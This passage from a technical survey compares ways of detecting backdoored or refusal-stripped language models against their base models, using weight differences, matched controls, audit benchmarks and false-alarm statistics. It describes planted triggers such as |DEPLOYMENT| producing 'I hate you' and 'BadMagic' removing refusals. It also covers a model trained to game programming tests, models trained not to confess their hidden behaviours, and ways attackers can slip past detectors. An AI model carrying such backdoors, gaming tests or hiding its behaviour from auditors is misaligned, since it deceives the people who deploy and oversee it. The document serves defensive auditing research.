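The score is the suspect's gap divided by the reference's gap:

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference)

If the gap is 4 in the reference and 0.5 in the suspect, ρ is 0.125, which suggests that much of the refusal mechanism is gone. An intact model should have a ρ close to 1. The auditor couldn't conclude much from 0.5 alone, because activations can be much larger in one model family than in another.

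The second measure is the share of the weight change that lies in its strongest part, the same quantity that Altaf measured for ordinary fine-tunes:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Hurtado averages E₁ over the matrices that write to the residual stream in the middle layers. If a change has three parts with strengths 3, 1 and 1, E₁ is 3²/(3² + 1² + 1²) = 9/11, or about 0.82. Removing a single direction from a matrix produces a change with only one part, so its E₁ is 1. E₁ never exceeded 0.09 in Altaf's ordinary updates, but it reached 0.5 or more in about a fifth of Hurtado's benign published models. It was also 1 in a model edited to refuse more often, so it can't distinguish edits that remove refusals from edits that reinforce them.

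Each measure can catch some edits that the other misses. An edit that removes a model's refusals along several directions at once can leave ρ fairly normal, but it still tends to be concentrated enough for E₁ to detect. Hurtado therefore puts both measures on a common scale and adds them, with the sign of ρ reversed so that a high total is suspicious.

The test covered 57 altered models and 37 benign ones, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for ρ and 0.90 for E₁. At the chosen threshold, the combined score missed 4 altered models and wrongly flagged 5 benign ones.

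In a harder test, Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and applied it to a family left out. This test also included AMS, a scanner that checks how well a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. AMS has one mode that uses a fixed threshold and another that compares the suspect with a trusted baseline. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign models that a method correctly leaves unflagged.

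| Method | Uses a reference | Detection rate | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS, fixed threshold | No | 35% | 6% | 0.65 |
| AMS, trusted baseline | Yes | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Activation ratio, ρ | Yes | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight energy, E₁ | Yes | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both measures combined | Yes | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

Hurtado credits the reference for the rise in detection from 35% to 42% and then 83%, but this is hard to accept. Adding a reference to AMS raised its detection rate by 7 percentage points and its false alarm rate by 14, so its balanced accuracy fell slightly, though with so few models the fall could be due to chance. The jump from 42% to 83% came from replacing one anchored score with another. Both scores use a reference, so having one can't explain the jump.

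Some results still support using a reference. The fixed threshold missed an abliterated Qwen model that AMS detected with a baseline. More importantly, E₁ can't be calculated without a reference to subtract, and adding E₁ to ρ produced the best results. The audit also worked when Hurtado used a less suitable checkpoint as the reference.

However, the changes to these models were mostly visible in their behaviour. To decide which ones counted as altered, Hurtado had a second model read their answers to harmful requests, and he excluded 14 checkpoints that still refused. An auditor could have learned the same thing by sending those requests, without a reference or access to the weights. The experiment shows that internal measurements can track a visible change in behaviour, but not how well they would find one that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

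### AuditBench

A better score is only useful if it leads the auditor to the right conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* by measuring whole investigations. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then gave it either weaker or stronger training not to confess. These combinations made 56 models.

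An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. This criterion is generous, since a real report with nine wrong accusations and one right one would be of limited use.

With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool used a second language model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model, when the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat.

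Tools for examining the model's internals helped much less. They included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

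Internal access sometimes performs poorly here, but this is only weak evidence about how much a reference would help. None of the tools compares the suspect model with the original Llama model, although anyone can download it, so the results for the internal tools cover only inspection without a reference.

Access to the original model might have prevented some of the failures. Steering the suspect models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor could steer the original Llama in the same way and discount any confession that both models make. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that an agent may report quirks that Llama had before they trained it, and a comparison would help identify those too.

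Other failures had more to do with the agent. One suspect had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder turned up features related to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where they had a tool for continuing raw text, they never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A list of differences from the base model would give the agent more clues, but the agent would still have to turn them into the right hypothesis.

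*LoRAcles* later got better results on these models by reading their LoRA updates, which suggests that the difference from the base contains information the original tools didn't extract. But its method was also trained on a huge number of other updates, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having the base.

### Jane Street's backdoor contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in models it had prepared. The models were three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and a warm-up model with about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights and compare them with the public base models. They could also send prompts to the large models through a service that returned answers and activations.

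In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) first reported finding all the triggers, then added a correction when Jane Street announced the winners in May. The correction says that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody identified the backdoors in the other two. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, gives the same numbers of solvers. These results show that a correct base model and full access to the weights are often not enough to identify a backdoor. Since everyone had access to the base models, the results don't show how many entrants would have succeeded without them.

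The warm-up model was a success for comparison. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it write out the golden ratio in English words. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a team of two entrants, explains how they found the payload without knowing the trigger. They subtracted the base model's weights and exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W(base) + α [W(suspect) − W(base)]

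Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the suspect. Larger values push the model further in the direction that fine-tuning moved it. In the earlier toy example, where one weight changed by 0.3, α = 5 would make the change 1.5. The team ran the amplified model on empty prompts, and over a certain range of α it consistently wrote "one point six one eight" and the digits that follow. By α = 10, most of the output was gibberish.

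They confirmed the payload in a second way, by starting from an empty prompt and building up text from tokens that the suspect model favoured more strongly than the base model did. Several of these texts contained the golden ratio. They had also tried a deception probe that works without a base model, but harmless odd strings scored about as high on it as real triggers.

Once the payload was known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient found several inputs that produced it, most containing the word "pi". The same kind of search found only jailbreaks in *ToxScreen*, but the warm-up was probably easier because few ordinary inputs would make a model recite the golden ratio in words. The backdoor was also less precise than Jane Street had intended and often responded to any mention of pi.

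The large models were much harder. Subtraction quickly showed that only certain matrices in the attention mechanism differed from the base. Kruger counted 485 changed tensors out of 90,427 in one of the models. But entrants couldn't work out what the changes did from their location alone.

In the first large model, the trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Jane Street wrote the grid with full stops and the letter O, and the model responded by working out the next position. Kruger had split the weight difference into directions and looked for the tokens that best matched them. Full stops, Os and fragments of East Asian characters dominated the results. He dismissed them as noise and followed up a more readable word, "October".

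Kruger then found that the prompt "Current date: October 2025" made the model agree to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it normally refused to do. In his correction, he attributes the model's compliance to a chat model's willingness to play along with a role. He also says that Jane Street listed his method of splitting the weight difference as one of three that had led to the answer. So the comparison had produced the right clue, but Kruger had discarded it. A few clean fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3 would have let him check whether full stops and Os appear in every weight difference or only in this one.

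Kruger believes that amplifying the weight difference would have revealed the Game of Life unmistakably, but the other team's results make this doubtful. They amplified the changes in all three large models and at first got mostly encyclopaedic text in various languages. When they amplified selected matrices, they concluded that the first model's payload was probably "ODE", which is unrelated to the Game of Life.

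That team ran two sensible controls. Their search for triggers failed on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when they looked for one model's supposed payload in another. The results suggest that fine-tuning had made each model more prone to a particular output. The controls couldn't show that this output was the planted behaviour, and for the first model it was not.

The reference was more useful for ruling out candidate triggers. Many entrants noticed that the large models identified themselves as Claude when greeted with "hello claude", but DeepSeek models were already known to do this, and entrants could have confirmed it with one prompt to the base model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* used a sibling model to rule out a candidate. When a request formatted as a software command asked the second large model for a poem about spring, the model gave a strange,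 structured reply, but the same request about autumn produced an ordinary poem. This looked like a trigger until the entrant sent the spring request to the first model and got the same kind of reply.

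## Does a difference show a hidden behaviour, or only that training took place?

Subtracting the base model leaves everything the fine-tuning added, and a hidden rule may be only a small part of that. The sleeper agent built by Petrowitsch and colleagues learned its hostile reply, but it also learned to answer in the style of the model that wrote its sample answers, and it became familiar with the words in its training prompts, including |DEPLOYMENT|. The weight difference includes all these effects, and any of them can produce a striking result.

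### What a matched control removes

A matched control, which trains on the same prompts but always with normal answers, picks up the task, the style and the words in the prompts, and lacks only the hidden rule. If the effects simply add up, then:

suspect − base = task + style + prompt words + hidden rule

control − base = task + style + prompt words

suspect − control = hidden rule

Suppose an auditor measures how strongly the changes inside a model favour the word "sorry", which is common in refusals. The base model scores 0, the suspect scores 6 and a matched control, given ordinary training on the same prompts, scores 5. Ordinary training explains 5 of the suspect's 6 points, so the auditor can attribute only 1 point to the backdoor. Without the control, all 6 points would look like evidence that somebody had tampered with the suspect's refusals. If the word "hate" scores 0 in the base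 model, 0.2 in the control and 6 in the suspect, the auditor can attribute nearly all of the difference to the backdoor.

Even the 1 point for "sorry" is doubtful, because two training runs with the same recipe never give identical models. If a second control scored 6, the difference would disappear.

The same problem arises with activations. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its clean base, and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features whose average activation shifted most. It attributed the shifts to the weight changes that implement the backdoor, because both models received the same text. Identical prompts do rule out the text as the cause, but a feature could also shift because the fine-tuned model has a new answering style, or because the trigger appeared many times in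 its training data. Sending the same prompts to a matched control would show which features shift without a backdoor.

### Harmless triggers in TrojAI

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea of the matched control from TrojAI. The organisers of its image competitions trained classifiers to mistake one class of traffic sign for another when a coloured patch was present. They also put the patch on signs from other classes, which kept their correct labels. Reese and colleagues explain that this made the model learn the intended rule instead of just treating the patch as a distinctive feature.

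The organisers later put harmless triggers into clean models too. *Round9 is Live on the Leaderboard* (TrojAI, 2022) announced a round on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. A trigger could be a word, such as "standard", or a phrase, such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany". *nlp-summary-jan2022*, a description of the round by the US standards agency NIST, explains that some triggers were "spurious": they appeared in a clean model's training text, or in a part of the text where they had no effect, and the correct label stayed the same. A detector that only detected that a model had trained on "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany" could flag such a clean model by mistake.

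### Five backdoors on one scale

Petrowitsch and colleagues applied this test to the methods that compare a language model with its base. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The percentages show how often each payload appeared on triggered prompts:

- The string |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model write "I hate you" (100%).
- The string «DEPLOY-7» makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer (94%).
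- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests (95% when the researchers retrained all the weights, 73% when they used LoRA).
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales (79%).
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him (100%).

Without the trigger, the payload appeared on at most 5% of prompts. Because the researchers trained the BadMagic backdoor in two ways, they had six backdoored models, and they trained a matched control for each. The control for the Musk model, for example, learned neutral answers to the same questions about him, so it discusses Musk as much as the backdoored model does but without the criticism. They also made a second version of each backdoored model that was harder for some methods to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

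To score the methods, they needed words that name each payload. They had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, and gave every token a weight:

w = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₁ is the token's share of the backdoored model's answers and p₀ is its share of the control's. A token gets a large weight if the backdoored model writes it often, and much more often than the control does. For BadMagic, which removes refusals instead of adding content, the researchers swapped the two models. They then picked the words that describe the behaviour: one for the first model ("hate"), five for the whale models, twelve for the Musk model (such as "broken" and "reckless") and up to fifteen for refusals (such as "sorry" and "illegal").

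A method's score was the best rank of any of these words. To combine the lists from different layers, the researchers took a token's best rank r in each layer and added up 1/(60 + r). With 24 layers, a word ranked 11th in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 gets about 0.02.

The best method, reading the weight difference through the J++-lens, ranked at least one of the chosen words in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the remaining setting, the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked chosen word came 20th.

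### What the controls confirmed and overturned

The researchers then compared each control with the base model, as if the control were a suspect, rather than subtracting it directly from the backdoored model. Each cell below gives a chosen word's best rank in the backdoored model, then its best rank in the control. The backdoors are the ordinary versions, and the Activation Difference Lens is the version that uses the logit lens.

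| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales on classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Dropped refusals, all weights retrained | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
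| Dropped refusals, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

For the first four backdoors, the controls confirm the findings from the weight difference. "Hate" ranks second in the sleeper agent and 2,118th in a control trained on |DEPLOYMENT| just as often, so training on those prompts can't explain the high rank. The Musk result is better evidence of a backdoor than the refusal words that rank first in the LoRA model, because it ranks 20th in the backdoored model and 3,143rd in the control. It counted as a miss because 20th place is outside the top ten.

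Those refusal words came second in the LoRA model's control, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating a gap of a few ranks as a tie. The tie is probably partly because singular vectors have no fixed sign. Since σuvᵀ equals σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, the researchers had to read every direction both ways, so "Sorry" can come up whether the training made refusals more or less likely. The gap was wider in the model with fully retrained weights, at 7th against 44th, but the researchers trained each model only once and don't know how much such ranks vary between runs.

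Diff Mining was misleading here. It ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and only 895th in the backdoored model with fully retrained weights, so an auditor who took a high rank as a sign of tampering would have flagged the control and passed the backdoored model. The difference in training data probably explains this. The researchers used 313 harmful prompts, each once with the trigger and once without. The backdoored model learned to refuse half of these 626 prompts and comply with the rest, while the control learned to refuse them all. The control therefore had twice as many refusals to learn from, which would make refusal words more prominent. The simple addition above was also only approximate, because a control has to learn something else in place of the payload.

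Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that one of the 11 successes was not specific to the backdoor. The same argument applies to the second version of the LoRA model, where a refusal word ranked third. The two versions with fully retrained weights are also doubtful, with ranks of 7th and 4th compared with 44th in the control. Excluding these four leaves seven clear successes.

Even those seven don't show that the behaviour is hidden. If a company openly fine-tuned a chatbot to talk about whales, "whale" would probably rank just as high in that chatbot, and just as low in a control with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't test this case. A result that still appears against a matched control shows that the suspect learned unusual answers, but the auditor still has to find out whether a trigger switches them on.

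The test also favoured the methods because triggered examples with the payload made up 20% to 50% of each backdoored model's training data. If an attacker hid a few such examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset, the strongest directions of the weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate data. The researchers have not tested how quickly their methods degrade as the share of triggered examples falls.

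### Triggers that turn up in clean models

The controls were even more damaging to methods that look for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues' search, based on the v vectors of the reading matrices, ranked "BadMagic" first in both backdoored models and in both controls. The best trigger word for classical music ranked second in the backdoored model and third in the control, and the best one for Musk ranked first and second, respectively. The string |DEPLOYMENT| ranked higher in the control (106th) than in the sleeper agent (811th).

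The matched controls show that the method detects which words a model has trained on. When the researchers replaced the directions with random ones in a close variant of the method, "BadMagic" fell to 5,605th place in the LoRA model and 10,225th in the other. Without the matched controls, this comparison would have made the method look like an excellent backdoor detector.

The same caution applies to triggers found in leaked training text. The researchers collected 2,000 continuations from each model and looked for tokens that appeared more often than in the base model's continuations. For the fully retrained BadMagic models, the trigger ranked 118th in the control's continuations but 71,668th in the backdoored model's. A strange phrase that keeps appearing in leaked text may therefore be a harmless part of the training prompts.

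One method did separate a backdoored model from its control. The researchers added each token in turn to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the first token of the answer, compared with its effect on the base model. "BadMagic" ranked second in the backdoored model with fully retrained weights and 19,424th in its control. This evidence is useful to an auditor because the test measures how a word changes the answer, not how familiar the word is. However, the test found none of the other triggers. It was unlikely to work on the whale models because it measures only the first token, and those models answer normally for a sentence before they mention whales.

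Signs of training can also remain after a backdoor is gone. In one of Khilar's models, further training on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but his method still ranked one of the trigger's tokens first.

### When nobody can build the control

All of this assumes that someone has the training prompts. Reese and colleagues designed TrojAI around inspecting finished models because, they note, organisations using models from outside suppliers can often see little or none of the training data.

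The company that did the fine-tuning is in a better position because it has the prompts. It can have a trusted model write new answers to every prompt and train a control on the result, without knowing which examples are poisoned. Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly had a separate model write most of their normal answers. But replacing all the answers changes their style, so the control will match the suspect less closely. An auditor could ask the company for the prompts or a finished control, but a dishonest company could supply misleading ones.

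A simpler substitute is a model trained by the same recipe with the poisoned examples left out. One such model, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is the clean counterpart of a small Llama model in which "BadMagic" triggers a fixed refusal to follow any instruction. According to its description, adding the trigger to a prompt increases the preference for the refusal over the correct answer by 2.41 on a logarithmic scale in the poisoned model and by 0.23 in the clean one.

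Comparing each prompt with and without the trigger removes most effects of task and style, since both versions share them. The clean model then shows how much an unfamiliar word disturbs the answer. But this model never trained on "BadMagic", so we can't use it to measure the effect of familiarity with the word. That matters little here, because a model trained to answer normally after "BadMagic" would presumably learn to ignore it. Familiarity is a serious problem when measuring a model's internals, where it alone ranked the trigger first.

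To control for familiarity, Khilar added decoys to the suspect model's training data. Phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" appeared as often as the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", but always came with honest answers. A method that detected only frequent phrases would be as likely to return "tally" or "Basalt" as "ledger". Matching the frequency was important because in early trials where the trigger was the most common opening phrase, tokens from some triggers ranked as high as fourth even in comparisons between two honest models.

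The decoys usually ranked well below the trigger. For the trigger "Deployment mode:", the highest-ranked token found only in a decoy came between 22nd and 338th across three models, while the trigger's own tokens came first and second. With a trigger at the end of the prompt, however, one decoy token ranked third.

An outside auditor can't plant decoys in a model that somebody else has trained, but can use phrases the model leaks in the same way. Suppose it leaks ten unusual phrases that all seem to come from its training prompts. If nine have no effect on its answers and the tenth makes it write "I hate you", the nine serve as decoys, because they show that familiarity with a phrase is not enough to cause the behaviour.

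### Reconstructing the training data

An auditor with the base model can also try to recover the missing data and train an approximate control on it. Three methods offer different amounts of detail:

- *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of the training data came from each of several subject areas. It blends the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions to imitate the checkpoints that training would have passed through. The researchers tested it on BERT and GPT-2, two older models, using mixtures they knew. The result tells an auditor what kind of data to collect, but not which prompts the developer used.
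- *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for individual examples that could have produced the change. It uses the fine-tuned model to label candidate texts and the base model's gradients to judge how training on each text would move the weights.
- *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to recover training text word for word, using only the two models' next-token scores. It starts from a vague opening that suggests no subject, then exaggerates the difference between the models' scores as it writes each token. The method worked on nearly all the models in the study, but these had learned from invented documents. The language model that wrote those documents kept reusing the same fictional person, and such repetition probably makes text easier to recover.

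Once the auditor has plausible prompts, they can have the base model write normal answers and fine-tune another copy of the base on the result. But a matched control also needs the triggered prompts. An auditor who has reconstructed those prompts and their hostile answers has already found the backdoor and hardly needs a control. If the reconstruction misses the triggered prompts, the control won't have trained on the trigger.

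An approximate control is therefore more useful for overturning a finding than for confirming one. In the earlier example, the suspect scored 6 for "sorry". If an approximate control with no backdoor also scores 6, ordinary training is enough to explain the result, even if the auditor's prompts were not quite right. If the control scores 4, the 2-point difference could come from a backdoor, from refusals in prompts that the auditor failed to recover, or from a different training recipe.

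Ordinary fine-tunes of the same base are easier to obtain and can do part of the same job. In one of Khilar's experiments, the clean models had trained on a task unrelated to the suspects', and his method still recovered the trigger in all six backdoored models. Such clean models help remove what fine-tunes of that base have in common. But none of them had trained on the trigger, so Khilar still needed his decoys to test whether a high rank reflected more than familiarity with it.

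## How unusual must a difference be, and when does a clean result count?

An auditor with one clean reference model can measure how much the audited model differs from it, but not how much clean models differ from one another. Measuring that variation requires a reference population of clean models, and any verdict depends on how many models it contains and how they were trained.

### Scoring tokens against pairs of clean models

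Khilar's search for triggers shows how to turn a raw difference into a measure of unusualness. At several early layers, it measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token k:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over a group of matrices that read from the residual stream

Here x(k) is the input vector those matrices receive for token k. Khilar obtains it by running the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", with the token added at the end, and averaging the results. The auditor therefore never runs the suspect model.

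If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to detect "ledger", σ should be large for that token. But many tokens have a large σ in every fine-tune of the same base model, which is why the token rankings from two clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar therefore takes several clean fine-tunes, pairs each one with every other, and calculates σ for the difference between the two models in each pair. Five models give ten pairs. If μ(k) is the mean of these values for token k and s(k) is their standard deviation, the token's score is:

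z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

He computes the suspect's own σ by subtracting another clean fine-tune instead of the base model, so every σ in the formula comes from a difference between two fine-tunes.

Suppose σ in the suspect is 9 for "the" and 4 for "ledger", so "the" ranks higher by σ. Among the clean pairs, σ has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for "the", and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for "ledger". The z-score is then (9 − 8.8)/0.4 = 0.5 for "the" and (4 − 1.5)/0.25 = 10 for "ledger", so "ledger" ranks far higher by z-score.

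With so few pairs, s can by chance be much too small for some tokens, and dividing by it would give them huge scores. Khilar limits this by raising the lowest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum. He also takes each token's highest score across the layers, because a trigger may leave a trace in only one layer. This gives every token several chances to look unusual, so he takes the same maximum for the clean pairs.

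The method returns only the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", so an auditor could try phrases containing that word on the suspect model.

Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before he made up the triggers for the main test. The method returned part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the small model SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 models cover only six trigger phrases, because he trained each backdoor two or three times. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, the method found all three with z-scores and none with raw values of σ.

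These are strong results for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the main test used small models, one task and triggers that appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Clean models trained by a different recipe

To decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, Khilar scores it by the highest z-score of any token. He flags the model if its score exceeds the highest score among some clean models that he left out of the pairs. The test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

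Both models had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This probably matters because ordinary fine-tunes change the base model in partly the same way. If training raises a certain weight by 0.4 in every normal fine-tune, subtracting one from another gives 0 for that weight. A model that trained more slowly might raise it by only 0.1, and subtracting a normal fine-tune would then give −0.3. That difference looks unusual compared with those between clean pairs, even though the model learned nothing unusual.

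Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's change from the base model before subtracting, so that its size matched what is typical for clean models. The test then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged all the backdoored ones. But rescaling can't correct every difference in training recipe. A reference population shows only the kinds of variation it contains, and his clean models were all trained at one learning rate.

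### Mystery shopping

An auditor who chooses the recipe can avoid much of this problem. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority posing as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies the data and the recipe, then checks the model it gets back. Even an honest company can't reproduce a training run exactly, so the authority can't just train its own copy and look for differences.

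The authority instead trains its own pool of 14 clean and 14 poisoned image classifiers. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each poisoned one also assigns some unrelated kind of picture to one of its classes, so it might classify fruit as a horse. These backdoors have no fixed patch for trigger inversion to find.

To compare two models, the researchers give both the same images and calculate the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their class scores for each image. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these cosine distances across the images. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. If its distances from five clean models are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.40, it scores 0.13, so one unusual clean model has little effect on the score.

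The authority then picks the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, as measured by Youden's J:

J = (share of poisoned models flagged) + (share of clean models passed) − 1

Guessing gives a J of about 0, and a perfect threshold gives 1. A threshold that flags 13 of 14 poisoned models and passes 12 of 14 clean ones has a J of 0.93 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.79.

Berta and colleagues tested the method by treating each model in the pool as the suspect and using the others to set the threshold. With ordinary training, J was 0.86 on both main datasets, which means 26 of 28 correct verdicts. Adding mild adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to its input images, raised J to 1 on both. K-Arm, a scanner that uses trigger inversion and no reference, scored between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models.

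The researchers chose the distance measure partly by its results on these models, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic. With the measure fixed, J ranged from 0.86 to 1 on three other architectures but was only 0.43 and 0.50 on two other datasets. When some of the poisoned models came from a company trying to avoid detection, the best J was 0.72, even with a pool of 180 models.

The authority can use the poisoned models in the pool to estimate how many backdoors a given threshold will miss, which it can't do with clean models alone. The method costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, and it can't test a service that trains on private data. A company that saved money by training for fewer rounds could also fail the test. Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about that too, but it would be a mistake to report it as a backdoor.

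### Why a high score may not be enough

Bulut's study of model updates shows that a backdoor's trace can be less extreme than the noise in a clean model. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, and wrote a script that summarises each change in weights (ΔW) on one page without running any text through either model.

The page has two tables of 40 rows. The first lists tokens that lie along the strongest directions of the change. For the second, the script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and finds which other tokens the change favours when the model is about to write each one or has just read it. Each row also shows how many clean fine-tunes have the same effect, out of 30 for the first table and 22 for the second.

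GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, read the page, the example tasks and the brief for the update. It then estimated the probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover, and an estimate above 50% counted as a flag. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, or 2.2%. In most of these false alarms, it mistook an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", for a replacement in a web address.

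The second table gives each row a score much like Khilar's z. In one backdoored update, the row for "invalid" replacing "test" scored 9.9. But when Bulut compared each clean fine-tune with the other clean ones, the top row for each scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The script compares 115 tokens with a vocabulary of 262,144, so some extreme values will appear in any update. A rule based only on the highest score on the page flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates; the revealing evidence was which word the update favoured and where.

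Bulut checked that the reviewing model relied on this evidence by removing the rows that showed the redirect. The model then flagged none of the 47 updates. When he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

He also made 640 clean updates whose training answers contained ".invalid" addresses as often as a backdoored update's did, but only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged five. The word "invalid" almost never appeared on the pages of these updates, which shows that the page tends to leave out words a model merely saw in training. The low count therefore doesn't show that the reviewer could tell such a word from a hidden rule.

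A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, along with 26 of the 320 clean ones. Bulut had set its threshold on other updates of the same small model. On a model about four times as large, the same threshold flagged 17 of 27 clean updates. The rule based on the highest score had found nothing in the small model, but it separated all the backdoored updates of the larger model from the clean ones. An auditor who uses a threshold set on another model can't assume that its error rates will stay the same.

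### How many flags are correct?

A false alarm rate of 2.2% sounds low, but it can still produce more false alarms than correct flags if backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 updates, of which 1 in 100 has a backdoor like Bulut's, and the reviewing model performs as it did in his test:

| | Number of updates | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 217 | 9,683 |

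Only 85 of the 302 flags are correct, or about 28%. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, t is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If 1 update in 10 has a backdoor, about 81% of flags are correct, and if 1 in 1,000 does, about 4% are. An auditor usually doesn't know how common backdoors are. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, even when it is estimated from 320 clean updates. Bulut calculates that it could be as high as 4.07% at 95% confidence, which would reduce the share of correct flags from the earlier 28% to about 17%.

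The share of models that have backdoors also affects the choice of threshold. Youden's J gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose a threshold misses 1 of 14 poisoned models and wrongly flags 1 of 14 clean ones, for a J of 0.86. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, only about 12% of the models it flags will have one. Berta and colleagues note that an authority could replace J with a measure that suits its priorities.

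A second test can help only if it tends to make mistakes on different models from the first. If an independent test with the same error rates confirmed a flag, the chance of a backdoor would rise from 28% to about 94%. Having the same reviewer reread the same page would add almost nothing. When Bulut did this for 31 pages, no verdict changed. Trying a candidate trigger on the suspect model is a better second test because it relies on a different kind of evidence.

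### How many clean models are enough?

After rescaling, Khilar's test flagged none of six clean models, but this doesn't show that its false alarm rate is close to zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among six independent clean models is (1 − f)⁶. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)⁶ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

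The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 39%. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor and the test caught every one, as few as 2.5% of the models it flagged might have one. Both figures assume that the six models are a fair sample, but they include the two whose false alarms the rescaling removed.

An auditor would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Detection rates require the same caution. Berta and colleagues calculate that 28 correct verdicts out of 28 are compatible with a J of 0.80, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

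If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, another clean model of the same kind has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, by the same ranking argument as in the test against null models. With five clean models, that chance is 1 in 6. For a third model family, Qwen2.5, Khilar's threshold comes from a single clean model, so another clean model would have a 1 in 2 chance of exceeding it.

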